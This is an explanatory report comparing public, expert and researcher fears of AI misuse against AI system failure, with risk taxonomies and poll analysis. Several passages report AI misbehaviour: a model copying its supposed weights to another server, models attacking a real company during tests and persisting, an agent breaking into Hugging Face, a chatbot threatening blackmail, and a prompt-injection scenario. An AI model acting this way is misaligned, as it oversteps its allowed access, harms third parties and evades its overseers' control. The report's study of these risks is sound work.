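# Why people fear AI misuse more than AI system failure

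## What counts as misuse and what counts as system failure

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% of American adults were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. An agent is a system that acts with little supervision, for instance by browsing the web or running code to finish a task. The two answers correspond roughly to the distinction between misuse and system failure, which AI risk researchers have drawn for years. Misuse is harm that a person or group causes on purpose with an AI system. System failure is harm that no human intended and that comes from how the system itself behaves. The system may be anything from a chatbot to the software that steers a car.

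Ranking the dangers of AI misuse and system failure requires some idea of what belongs to each. Many events are easy to classify, but plenty could count as both.

### The terms

Fraud is a typical case of misuse. Scammers clone the voice of a company executive or a relative and talk the victim into sending money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes executives who authorised transfers of millions to such impostors.

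Some definitions are narrower. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm, counts something as misuse only if the user acts against the developer's intent. That suits a company planning its own safeguards, but it leaves out a developer who builds a system to hurt people. Other writers and some surveys use the word more broadly, to include careless or improper use.

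One of the two main forms of system failure is the accident, which is harm from a system that errs or breaks down, such as one that gives a wrong medical diagnosis. Shah and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a power grid and causes a power cut by overloading a transmission line, because it lacks the information that the line needs maintenance.

In misalignment, by contrast, the system competently pursues something its developers or users did not want. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It could still find its way around, but it had learned the wrong goal. A more serious example from the same review is an early version of a leading chatbot, which produced a message threatening to blackmail, hack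 and expose a user.

Mistakes and misalignment are treated separately mostly because their remedies differ. Shah and colleagues list better capabilities among the remedies for mistakes, since an agent running a power grid will burn out fewer lines if it knows more about the grid. More capability may do nothing for misalignment, or may make it worse. Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to find and exploit behaviour that their training rewards by mistake.

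Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human control and people cannot easily regain it. For example, an agent might copy itself to computers its owners cannot reach and keep running after they try to shut it down. In at least one laboratory study, researchers presented files to a model as its own code and weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and the model copied them to a new server, though nothing escaped.

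People often classify loss of control as system failure, but the term describes an outcome that can have different causes. A misaligned system might cause it, but so might a person who deliberately instructs a system to evade oversight, a possibility that Bengio and colleagues discuss. The second case would be misuse. They also distinguish a "passive" loss of control, in which society comes to rely on AI for so many decisions that people no longer effectively make them. This involves no malicious actor and perhaps no malfunction.

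Structural risk is harm that arises from how AI changes competition, work or power, without one culprit or one failure. The standard example concerns nuclear weapons. A state confident that it can survive a first strike and hit back has less reason to launch early in a crisis. If AI helps its rivals track submarines and mobile missiles, the state becomes less confident, and even a government with purely defensive aims comes under pressure to escalate. A war could follow even though no AI system fired anything and every AI system worked as its makers intended.

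### How researchers divide the risks

The nuclear example comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. By then, people usually divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories tend to pick out only the last step in the chain of causes: the person who misused the technology, or the system that behaved in an unintended way. Policy then concentrates on that step too, with punishments for culprits and guidelines for engineers. They added structure as a third perspective to draw attention to the earlier steps. They compared the problem to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than which event set it off.

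Shah and colleagues later turned this idea into something like a test. A harm is structural if nobody could have prevented it by changing only one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls.

Bengio and colleagues also use three categories. Misuse, which they also call malicious use, covers manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI-generated content used for crime. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks come from widespread deployment across society and the economy. Bengio and colleagues examine two of these, the effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices. The three schemes line up roughly as follows.

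| Source of the harm | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Shah and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person means to do harm | Misuse | Misuse | Misuse |
| The system errs | Accident | Mistakes | Malfunctions |
| The system pursues something unwanted | Accident | Misalignment | Malfunctions |
| No single culprit or fault | Structure | Structural risks | Systemic risks |

These rows are only a rough guide. Bengio and colleagues warn that their categories are "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive", and their own chapters show this. Their discussion of manipulation under malicious use, for example, includes companion apps that developers have tuned to keep people engaged and that can foster psychological dependence without anyone intending it. Shah and colleagues give a similar warning about their scheme. They imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help smuggle out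 its own weights, which would be both misalignment and misuse.

### Four cases on or near the line

Suppose someone asks an AI agent to summarise a website, and the page contains hidden text that instructs the agent to send the user's private files to a stranger. Security researchers call this a prompt injection. Neither the user nor the developer meant any harm, but the attacker did and used an AI system to cause it, so the case is misuse, even though the system belonged to someone else. It fits badly with Shah and colleagues' definition, in which the user gives the harmful instruction. Bengio and colleagues describe the attack in their section on reliability, in a box on how attackers can cause systems to fail, and refer readers to their section on cyberattacks for more. Both placements are defensible, because the motive is criminal and the weakness is technical, but this means that two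 people counting incidents could classify the same theft differently, one as misuse and the other as system failure.

Recklessness is harder to classify because a person is to blame for harm they did not intend. In early 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone. Commentators initially blamed the car's vision system, but as Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount, investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. They accepted a danger but did not want anyone to die, so the crash, classified by intent, was an accident with a structural cause. Harm caused by an operator who ignores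 a system's warnings and hopes for the best is also an accident. Calling these cases accidents does not excuse the people involved, because whether someone intended a harm is a separate question from whether they deserve blame for it. A survey that counts careless use as misuse would classify the Uber crash as misuse.

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed several cases in which a model broke into real systems during a test. The testers had given Claude mock hacking exercises and told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one exercise, a model attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. The classification is slightly complicated because the testers did want an attack, but only on the fictional target. Nobody intended the harm, so it was system failure. Anthropic's view of what kind of failure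 it was changed over time. In July it called the incidents "closer to operational failures", which would make them accidents caused by human error. In September, after a longer investigation, it classed the behaviour as misalignment because the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had kept at their task even when this could do damage.

The revision seems right, since a mistakenly open connection explains how a model could reach a real company but not why it would attack one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also covers a case from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. In that case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and it still took unauthorised actions.

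Finally, a fraudster may ask a chatbot for a convincing message to a pensioner and get one. This is misuse on any of the definitions above, and it is common enough that Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes scams and fraud among the operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. If the developer trained the chatbot to refuse such requests, the answer is also a failure of a safeguard. But the harm still happened because a person set out to cause it, and a chatbot with no safeguards could have given the same answer without malfunctioning.

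The fraudster example also shows why fixing one danger may not fix the other. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that future systems with general intelligence could be aligned, in the sense of sharing our goals, and still leave a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. They also argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk. This could happen because a system that carries out its user's wishes more faithfully is also more useful to a user with harmful aims. But they argue that it is possible to develop alignment methods that don't increase the risk of misuse.

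### Perceived risk, expected harm and calibration

Perceived risk is how dangerous people judge something to be, as measured by surveys and experiments. Expected harm is the sum of each possible outcome's probability multiplied by its severity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a three-round survey of 272 experts on 24 AI risks, cites an international risk management standard that recommends setting priorities this way.

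A danger can have the higher expected harm even if it is unlikely to kill anyone. Suppose, hypothetically, that one danger is certain to kill 50 people next year and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million. The second ranks higher, with 100 expected deaths against 50, although it will almost certainly kill nobody. If its chance is really 1 in 30,000, its expected deaths fall to about 33 and the first danger ranks higher. No one could tell those two probabilities apart by looking at the past few years.

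A poll answer also need not be an estimate of expected harm. People may be more concerned about misuse because they think it is more likely, because they think it is worse, or because deliberate harm makes them angrier. A split of 52% to 33% shows how many people chose each danger, but not how much bigger the majority thinks its chosen danger is.

A ranking is well calibrated if its order matches the order of expected harm, as far as evidence can show. This standard is fairly modest, since someone who overestimates both misuse and system failure tenfold still gets the order right. But it requires some agreement on the period, because a ranking could be right for next year and wrong for the next thirty, and on how to classify cases like the hijacked agent. It also requires a common scale for severity, and it is not obvious how many deaths equal the loss of a democracy. Saeri and colleagues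 put "authoritarian lock-in" on the same level of their scale as a million deaths, but concede that it might belong nearer to 100 million.

Forecasters use "calibrated" in a stricter sense for probabilities. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on each of 1,000 days, it should rain on about 100 of them. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes, and forecasts of AI catastrophes don't have outcomes yet. The experts Saeri and colleagues questioned gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by late 2030 if organisations and governments added no new safeguards. Catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

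Waiting until 2031 will only partly test the experts' forecasts. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, there would still be about a 15% chance of no catastrophe (0.9^18), so five years without one would be weak evidence against the experts. The real risks are not independent either. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system helping someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under two of their headings, so the 18 forecasts amount to fewer than 18 separate tests. If governments add safeguards, the scenario the forecasts assume will not have happened, and nobody will be able to score them. Even a catastrophe might not settle whether misuse or system failure is worse, because the highest-rated risk, AI with dangerous capabilities, could do its damage through either. Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as a summary of what experts believe, not as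 calibrated frequencies.

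## How the public ranks the two risks

### The Quinnipiac question

A national Quinnipiac University poll of American adults, released on 30 September 2026, asked whether they were more concerned about "AI being used by humans to do harm to humanity" or "autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity". Harm by humans using AI was chosen by 52%, and harm by autonomous agents by 33%. Another 12% had no opinion, and 2% volunteered that they expected no harm to humanity.

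Sampling error can't explain misuse's 19-point lead. In a simple random sample of 1,000 people, the margin of error on a lead that size would be about six points. Weighting makes real polls somewhat less precise, but not enough to triple that margin. Misuse would still have led, 52% to 45%, if everyone without an opinion had chosen the agents.

The wording is a bigger problem. The option about autonomous agents harming humanity describes misalignment or loss of control fairly well, but not most accidents. Neither option clearly fits someone who mainly fears a hospital system misreading scans. The other option doesn't specify which humans, so it covers fraudsters, terrorists, governments and possibly the AI companies, whose leaders 74% of respondents trusted little or not at all. The question therefore compared almost all misuse with only part of system failure. Because both options mention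 humanity, respondents may also have been thinking more of catastrophes than of smaller harms such as phone scams that use cloned voices.

The poll followed a summer of news about AI agents, including the break-ins by Anthropic's models. Quinnipiac University Poll introduced its results by referring to "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". A majority still chose misuse, although such news might have been expected to push people towards system failure.

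We can't tell whether the news changed anyone's mind, because the pollsters gave no earlier figure for this question. They do track other questions. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) reported that 74% of adults thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025. Without an earlier figure for the question about humans and agents, the 33% could be a peak, a low point or the usual level.

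In the September poll, 73% of adults were also very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Since this 73% and the 52% who picked misuse as the greater concern add up to 125%, at least a quarter of adults must have given both answers. If the two answers were unrelated, the overlap would be about 38%. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac University, summarized the results by saying that Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others, but the question didn't measure how much more worried they were.

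Respondents also apparently could not answer "both equally", since the published results contain no such answer. Other questions suggest that many would have chosen it. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives, 53% chose harm and 34% good. Gallup (2026), in research with Bentley University, let people answer that AI does equal amounts of both, and 52% did, while 39% chose harm. The two questions are not fully comparable, since only Quinnipiac's was about daily life. But the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, also found that many people chose a middle answer. Asked about AI's effect on the United States over the next ten years, 39% expected a negative impact, 18% a positive one and 35% an equal mix.

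A middle option would therefore probably have lowered both the 52% and the 33%. It would have changed their order only if people who leaned towards misuse were much more likely to choose it than people who leaned towards agents, and there is no obvious reason why they would be.

### Most people worry about both

Majorities say they fear system failure when polls ask about it on its own, so the 33% doesn't mean that few people fear it. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a report on the network's September poll, most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

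*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Politico surveyed more than 2,000 adults in September and about two-thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. About 17% were almost certain that it could, while 22% put the risk between very small and zero. In October, Ipsos asked a similar question for ABC News and the Washington Post, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

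Within about a month, pollsters variously put the share of Americans who fear for humanity's survival at 73%, two-thirds and one-third. These results are compatible, because someone who gives extinction a one-in-ten chance could easily be "somewhat concerned" about it and might call the chance moderate, but not high. But a journalist could use these results to report either mass terror or a worried minority. Landymore's headline described terror, which is a strong word for people who see a moderate chance of extinction.

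The answers to these questions are at least a rough measure of how many people fear system failure, because the natural reading of "AI could destroy humanity" is that the AI does it. But the questions don't specify how humanity would end, and extinction could also result from misuse, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen.

Answers also vary by party, though less than on many American political questions. In the Ipsos poll, 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. In Politico's poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate chance.

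The highest figure connected with system failure comes from a poll by AP-NORC, a polling centre run jointly by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Most Democrats and most Republicans agreed. The question was about government priorities, though, and people can think a precaution is important without worrying much about the danger. About as many gave the same importance to protecting workers. The other priorities that Ortutay and Sanders describe concern the environment, economic growth, innovation and competition with China. Stopping criminals from using AI is not among them, so the poll can't show whether people consider human control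 more important than that.

In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes. That wording fairly clearly excludes misuse, but it covers structural risks as well as system failure. People could agree with several statements, and 51.7% also expected valuable unintended outcomes.

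People who worry more about one AI risk also tend to worry more about others, according to a study for the website Clearer Thinking. Travis M., in *Study Report*, asked 403 Americans in October 2025 to rate 16 concerns about AI. The average correlation between two concerns was 0.48, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A single underlying factor, something like overall worry about AI, accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. Part of this may be because some people give high ratings whatever the question. Even so, the findings suggest that the public isn't split into one camp afraid of criminals and another afraid of machines, as the Quinnipiac result might imply, and they are hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of misuse replaces fear of system failure.

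Support for safeguards is broad as well. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. By the same overlap calculation as before, at least 38% of adults both supported those standards and said misuse concerned them more. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) adds that 81% put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation, while 14% put innovation first. People who fear misuse most seem to want safety standards for AI companies as well as action against those who misuse AI.

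### Rating each danger separately

Three concerns that are mainly about misuse ranked highest in the study by Travis M., which didn't make people choose between risks. Participants saw the 16 concerns one at a time, in random order, and rated each from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Misinformation, including deepfakes, had the highest average rating, followed by scams and manipulation of individuals, and then by authoritarian control. The elimination of jobs came fourth, the gradual surrender of decisions to AI systems seventh, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at everything, thirteenth.

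Many items next to each other in the ranking were statistically indistinguishable, but the top three scored clearly higher than everything from fifth place down. Misuse's lead over loss of control therefore doesn't depend on forcing people to choose between them. Even the lower-ranked concerns averaged above 2, the score for "somewhat concerned", except for the possible suffering of AI systems.

Half the participants read only a one-sentence definition of each concern, while the other half also read a longer description with examples. Average ratings were 0.14 points higher with the longer texts, but the difference was not statistically significant. So how vividly a survey describes the dangers doesn't seem to affect the general level of worry much, although a sample of about 400 could miss a small effect.

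The study has two weaknesses as a measure of public opinion. Its participants came from an online recruitment platform, and 74% of them reported at least moderate knowledge of AI. It also had no item for ordinary mistakes, such as false answers or wrong diagnoses. The closest item, bias and discrimination, ranked tenth. Like the Quinnipiac question, the study mostly compared misuse with AI takeover, and hardly at all with AI mistakes.

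The Ipsos poll has a larger sample, 2,545 adults according to 960 WELI's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026), but its top item is difficult to classify. ABC News reports that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. The item leaves open who is behind the attack. A few years earlier, most people would presumably have pictured a criminal with a new tool. By October 2026, they could just as well have been thinking of a model that attacked a company on its own during a test. The 73% is therefore not evidence that people fear either risk more.

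### Worries that fit neither category

In the Ipsos poll, the elimination of many jobs ranked next after hacking, with 65% calling it a high risk. People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI followed at 62%, and rising economic inequality at 54%. These risks are mostly structural, and far more people rated each of them high than rated extinction high.

The choice between misuse and system failure can leave out job loss, which worries many people. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was jobs, including his own, and described self-driving trucks running on the motorway around the clock. His fear fits neither category, because the trucks would be working as intended and nobody would be using them to hurt him.

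When pollsters ask about privacy, it worries even more people than jobs do. In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked what impact AI would have on various areas of life over the next ten years. Of those surveyed, 69% expected a negative impact on personal privacy and data security, 61% on children's safety online, 58% on jobs and 51% on the accuracy of online news and information. Opinions on jobs varied by party and age. A negative impact was expected by 66% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans, and by 69% of people under 30 and 50% of those aged 65 or over. Concern about privacy varied less by age, with 72% of the youngest group and 64% of the oldest expecting harm.

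Questions like these measure which losses people fear, but not how they expect those losses to happen. A thief might use AI to steal someone's medical records, a chatbot might reveal them by mistake, or a company might legally feed them into its next model. Worry about any of the three would count towards the 69%. Perhaps few people sort their worries by intent until a pollster asks them to. If so, the 52% and the 33% partly reflect opinions formed on the spot.

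The way a pollster divides up the dangers can also affect how they rank. Clearer Thinking listed scams, misinformation, authoritarian control and weaponised drones as four concerns. This doesn't distort the results when people rate each item separately. But if they had to pick one top concern from that list, the vote for misuse would be split four ways, and a danger with just one entry, such as job loss, could come first even if more people feared misuse overall.

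### Answers in people's own words

For *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), the polling company Civiqs asked people to say in their own words how they thought AI was unsafe, and analysed 4,565 answers. It used AI to sort the answers, had its staff review the result, and placed each person under the concern they expressed most strongly. Mistakes, misinformation and false output came first with 21%, followed by malicious use by bad actors (14%), a lack of control and regulation (12%), dependence on AI (11%), job loss and other economic effects (9%), deepfakes and impersonation (8%), AI becoming autonomous (8%), privacy (7%) and bias (7%).

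This result comes closest to reversing the Quinnipiac ranking, but whether it does depends on which concerns count as misuse and which as system failure. Deepfakes and impersonation are mostly misuse, which brings the misuse total to 22%. The system failure total could vary widely depending on which concerns are included.

| What counts as system failure | System failure | Misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous AI only | 8% | 22% |
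| Autonomous AI and mistakes | 29% | 22% |
| Autonomous AI, mistakes and bias | 36% | 22% |

The first row is closest to Quinnipiac's choice between humans and autonomous agents, and misuse is well ahead in it. In the second row, adding mistakes puts system failure ahead. But the published categories can't settle the order, because some answers counted as system failure may be about misuse. In the mistakes category, one person complained that AI had given them wrong information several times, which is plainly an accident. Another said it was too easy to spread misinformation, which sounds more like a complaint about people. If one in six answers in that category were about deliberate falsehoods, the two totals in the second row would be level at 25.5%. In the third row it would take one in three, though some of the complaints about bias also accused programmers of manipulation.

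The question's wording probably increased the number of answers about mistakes, because people use "unsafe" to describe products, including unreliable ones. Users can also see mistakes for themselves. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 Americans scenarios about an imaginary chatbot, such as one in which a cook asks it for nut-free recipes. Participants were widely aware of failures that show up in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often unaware of problems that begin earlier, such as in how developers collect data. The Civiqs answers date from 2025, before the break-ins of 2026, so the same question might now produce more answers about autonomous AI.

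The polls give solid evidence that people fear misuse more than AI that acts on its own. Misuse ranks higher in the forced choice, in Clearer Thinking's separate ratings, and in the open answers, where malicious use leads autonomous AI by 14% to 8% even with deepfakes excluded. The polls don't establish that people fear misuse more than system failure as a whole. Only the Civiqs question fairly compared misuse with everyday mistakes, and mistakes may well have ranked higher. All of these polls surveyed Americans, so they are a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. A better poll would offer mistakes as a third option, let people answer "equally", and repeat the question a year later.

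## How officials, security specialists and AI researchers rank them

National security professionals and AI researchers mostly rank the two risks in the same order as the public. In the main survey of each group, more people name deliberate misuse as a top concern than AI that acts on its own. Nuclear specialists are the clearest exception, because within their own field they fear a machine's mistake more than an enemy's attack. Elected officials' ranking is less clear, since the surveys of them are older and mostly cover other questions.

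### The national security survey

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, asked 111 national security practitioners more than 70 questions about AI between 30 April and 15 July 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 87% of them worked or had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. They included retired generals, diplomats and intelligence officials.

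In answer to one question, respondents named the top three threats from AI to US national security. Adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, was named by 72%, followed by automated disinformation and narrative manipulation at 51%. Cybersecurity vulnerabilities in AI systems tied with humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems at 39%.

The 72% isn't comparable with the 52% in the Quinnipiac poll. These respondents could pick three answers and Quinnipiac's could pick only one, so some of the 72% may have ranked misuse third, behind a danger that involves no attacker. Some may also have meant something broader than misuse. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues link the result to worry that rivals' AI will erode American technological superiority, which a rival could do without using AI to harm anyone.

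The institute sent 350 invitations through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others, so a margin of error would mean little. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that the sample probably overrepresents people who already consider AI an important policy issue. All participants saw the answer options in the same order, which can favour the options listed first.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely, funded the survey. If the funder's views had influenced the answers, loss of control would presumably have ranked higher. The funding therefore gives little reason to doubt that misuse came first, but somewhat more reason to be careful with the survey's figures on loss of control.

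### Did the list of options favour misuse?

Disinformation campaigns are usually deliberate, so misuse took up at least two options, which finished first and second. This doesn't fit the suspicion that misuse came first only because it had one option while the votes for system failure were split among several.

None of the four leading options is plainly a system failure, such as an accident or a misaligned system. Ceding agency to AI is the passive kind of loss of control, which can happen without a malfunction. Vulnerabilities in AI systems are technical flaws, but they typically do damage when an attacker exploits them, as in a prompt injection.

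The top four threats don't account for all the votes. If every respondent used all three choices, the shares for the whole list add up to 300%, and the top four make up 201 points of that. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release for the survey, adds that 6% chose AI's power to infer sensitive information. That leaves about 93 points for other threats. None of those threats can have exceeded 39%, so there must be at least three of them.

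Adversarial misuse and disinformation together drew 123 points. If ceding agency counts as system failure, system failure would need another 84 of the 93 leftover points to draw level, which is possible but unlikely. If vulnerabilities in AI systems count too, it would need only 45 of the 93, which is quite plausible. The headline shares alone therefore show that misuse was the top single threat, but not that it outranked all kinds of system failure combined.

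The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* describes an assessment for Australia in which 64 experts considered a clearer list of five threats. One was unreliable agents, which fabricate things or lack the competence that users assume. Another was agents that pursue goals their users never set. These correspond closely to accidents and misalignment. The assessment kept both separate from the misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of their safety measures, so experts can rate all three dangers without guessing where a rogue agent belongs.

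### A one-in-three chance of losing control

The same security professionals' median estimate was a 33% chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, and 87% of them put the chance at 10% or higher. Given those estimates, one might have expected them to rank loss of control above misuse.

The 33% in the full report is a median probability, meaning that half of the respondents put the chance of loss of control at about one in three or higher. The press release instead presents it as the share of respondents who "expected that scenario to occur within 10 years". The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, so between a quarter and a half of respondents thought loss of control more likely than not.

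The press release also describes AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it", a condition missing from the full report's account of the question. An agent that escaped for a week before its owners shut it down would therefore fit the report's description but not the press release's.

At the launch event, the lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, gave a third version, saying that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). Their median estimate of one in three doesn't support that description, and the spread of answers suggests that these experts disagree deeply. They also split evenly on whether reliable warning signs would precede human-level AI, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical.

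Even so, 33% is high for a danger that didn't top the list, and severity is probably part of the explanation. When asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, 26% of respondents said at least 10%, but most gave lower figures, commonly between 1% and 5%. A majority put the chance of extinction within the next 50 years below 1%.

A respondent might give loss of control within ten years a 33% chance and a catastrophe that kills 10 million people a 5% chance. These numbers imply that at most about 15% of losses of control (5 divided by 33) would lead to that many deaths. The respondent could therefore consistently think AI might escape human control and still consider an engineered pathogen the greater threat.

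In their written answers, several respondents described loss of control as a gradual weakening of human oversight, and one worried about "not fully understanding what all has been outsourced to AI". This is close to the option about ceding agency, which 39% ranked in their top three. So loss of control did appear in the ranking, but many seem to have understood it as something slower than a machine takeover. A smaller group insisted that their colleagues underrate it.

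Timing may also matter, because the median respondent expects AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains by 2032, within the period the ten-year question covers. Someone could reasonably rank criminals and hostile states first among current threats and still expect a different order by then.

The press release leads with another claim, that most of the experts thought an AI-caused catastrophe was at least as likely as they were prepared to accept. This is based on the 56 respondents who gave definite answers to both of the relevant questions, 61% of whom put the risk at or above their own limit. That is about 34 people, less than a third of the full sample. The catastrophe could come from either misuse or system failure, so the result doesn't help to rank them.

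The survey closed before the summer's most prominent incidents. Six days later, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tkeshelashvili said in the press release that such incidents would certainly have influenced the results. They might well have raised the 33%. It is less clear that they would have changed the order, since the public still ranked misuse first in September, after weeks of news about them.

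### Nuclear and military risks

Forty-two respondents, mostly specialists in defence or in weapons of mass destruction, answered extra questions about nuclear weapons. When they ranked the risks AI poses to nuclear weapons systems, 62% put erroneous or ambiguous AI recommendations in their top three. The same share chose automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it) under time pressure, and 52% chose limited transparency. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues conclude that these specialists mainly feared flawed machine judgement and overreliance on it, "not sabotage".

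In their written answers, the specialists most feared an unplanned nuclear launch. In a typical scenario, an AI system raised a false alarm during a crisis, and leaders with only minutes to decide believed it. Some scenarios involved spoofed data, so an enemy might have caused the false alarm, but the specialists' fear was still that the system would be wrong and people would trust it.

A question to the whole sample about AI in the armed forces produced a similar result. The top concern, which 62% ranked in their top three, was that AI would speed up operations beyond what human commanders can manage. Weapons that kill without human authorisation had the second-highest average rank, followed by adversaries whose AI erodes American superiority. The concern about speed is largely a structural risk, since the pace could be dangerous even if every system worked as designed.

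Of the 25 respondents who answered the section on chemical and biological weapons, 64% were very or extremely concerned that AI worsens the dual-use problem in biology, where the same research can serve medicine or weapons. In the cybersecurity section, which 42 people answered, 90% rated AI-assisted discovery and exploitation of software flaws a critical or high risk. That question listed only things an attacker could use, so it couldn't measure fear of system failure. A separate question covered one kind of failure, in which an AI system goes beyond its assigned task in cyberspace. Nobody was highly confident that the system's operators could regain control, and only 28% were somewhat confident.

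These groups are small, and in the nuclear section one person accounts for more than two percentage points. But the difference between the fields makes sense. In biology, the worry is about AI used by a terrorist or a hostile state. In nuclear command, the AI system would belong to the respondents' own government, and their leaders would have to rely on its warnings. So the same profession can rank misuse first for AI in general and error first for the systems it might have to operate.

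The respondents also wanted firm limits on what machines may decide. 96% agreed that any decision to use nuclear weapons must be a human one, and 70% opposed letting AI start military actions that could escalate a conflict between states. The red line on mass surveillance, the one closest to deliberate misuse by a government, had the least support, at 52%. These answers are consistent with their ranking of the threats, because a government can forbid its own systems to launch missiles, but such a rule won't stop a terrorist from using AI to make a pathogen.

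### AI researchers

In the largest survey to ask AI researchers about their worries in their own words, the most common answer to "What one thing most worries you about AI?" was malicious use. The researchers answered in June and July 2024, and O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues published the results from University College London in March 2026, in *What are AI researchers worried about?*

The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. Malicious use appeared in 10.6% of answers, misuse in 9.9%, misinformation in 8.8% and jobs in 7.1%. Performance, meaning false answers and other limits on accuracy, appeared in 4.0%, as did alignment and control. Existential risk appeared in 3.4%.

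The first two categories add up to a fifth of AI researchers, but that total doesn't show how many worry most about deliberate harm. O'Donovan and colleagues define misuse as incorrect or inappropriate use, which covers a careless doctor as well as a fraudster. Only "malicious use" requires an intention to harm. The line between the two isn't firm, because their example of misuse is an answer about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which sounds more like malice than carelessness.

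System failure is also spread across several categories. The totals below leave out the ambiguous misuse category. They are upper limits, because one answer can fall into two categories.

| Worry | Categories included | Share of answers, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | Malicious use, manipulation, fraud | 13.4% |
| Deliberate misuse and misinformation | As above, plus misinformation | 22.2% |
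| AI acting on its own | Alignment and control, existential risk | 7.4% |
| AI acting on its own, and mistakes | As above, plus performance | 11.4% |
| AI acting on its own, mistakes and bias | As above, plus bias | 15.9% |

Malicious use alone accounts for 10.6%, compared with 7.4% for AI acting on its own. Adding two vaguer categories, advanced AI (2.0%) and unspecified fears about safety (1.6%), would raise the second figure to at most 11% and roughly close the gap, though some of those answers were probably about other things. If mistakes and bias also count toward the second figure, the order depends on how much of the misinformation category was about deliberate lies. The Civiqs poll of the public had the same problem.

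O'Donovan and colleagues put more emphasis on the existential risk figure, which they round to 3% and present as a corrective to the attention such risks receive. The figure shows that few researchers worry most about extinction or a comparable disaster, but not how many consider one possible. Respondents could name only one main worry, and a researcher who gives human extinction a 5% chance may still worry most about students who no longer learn to write.

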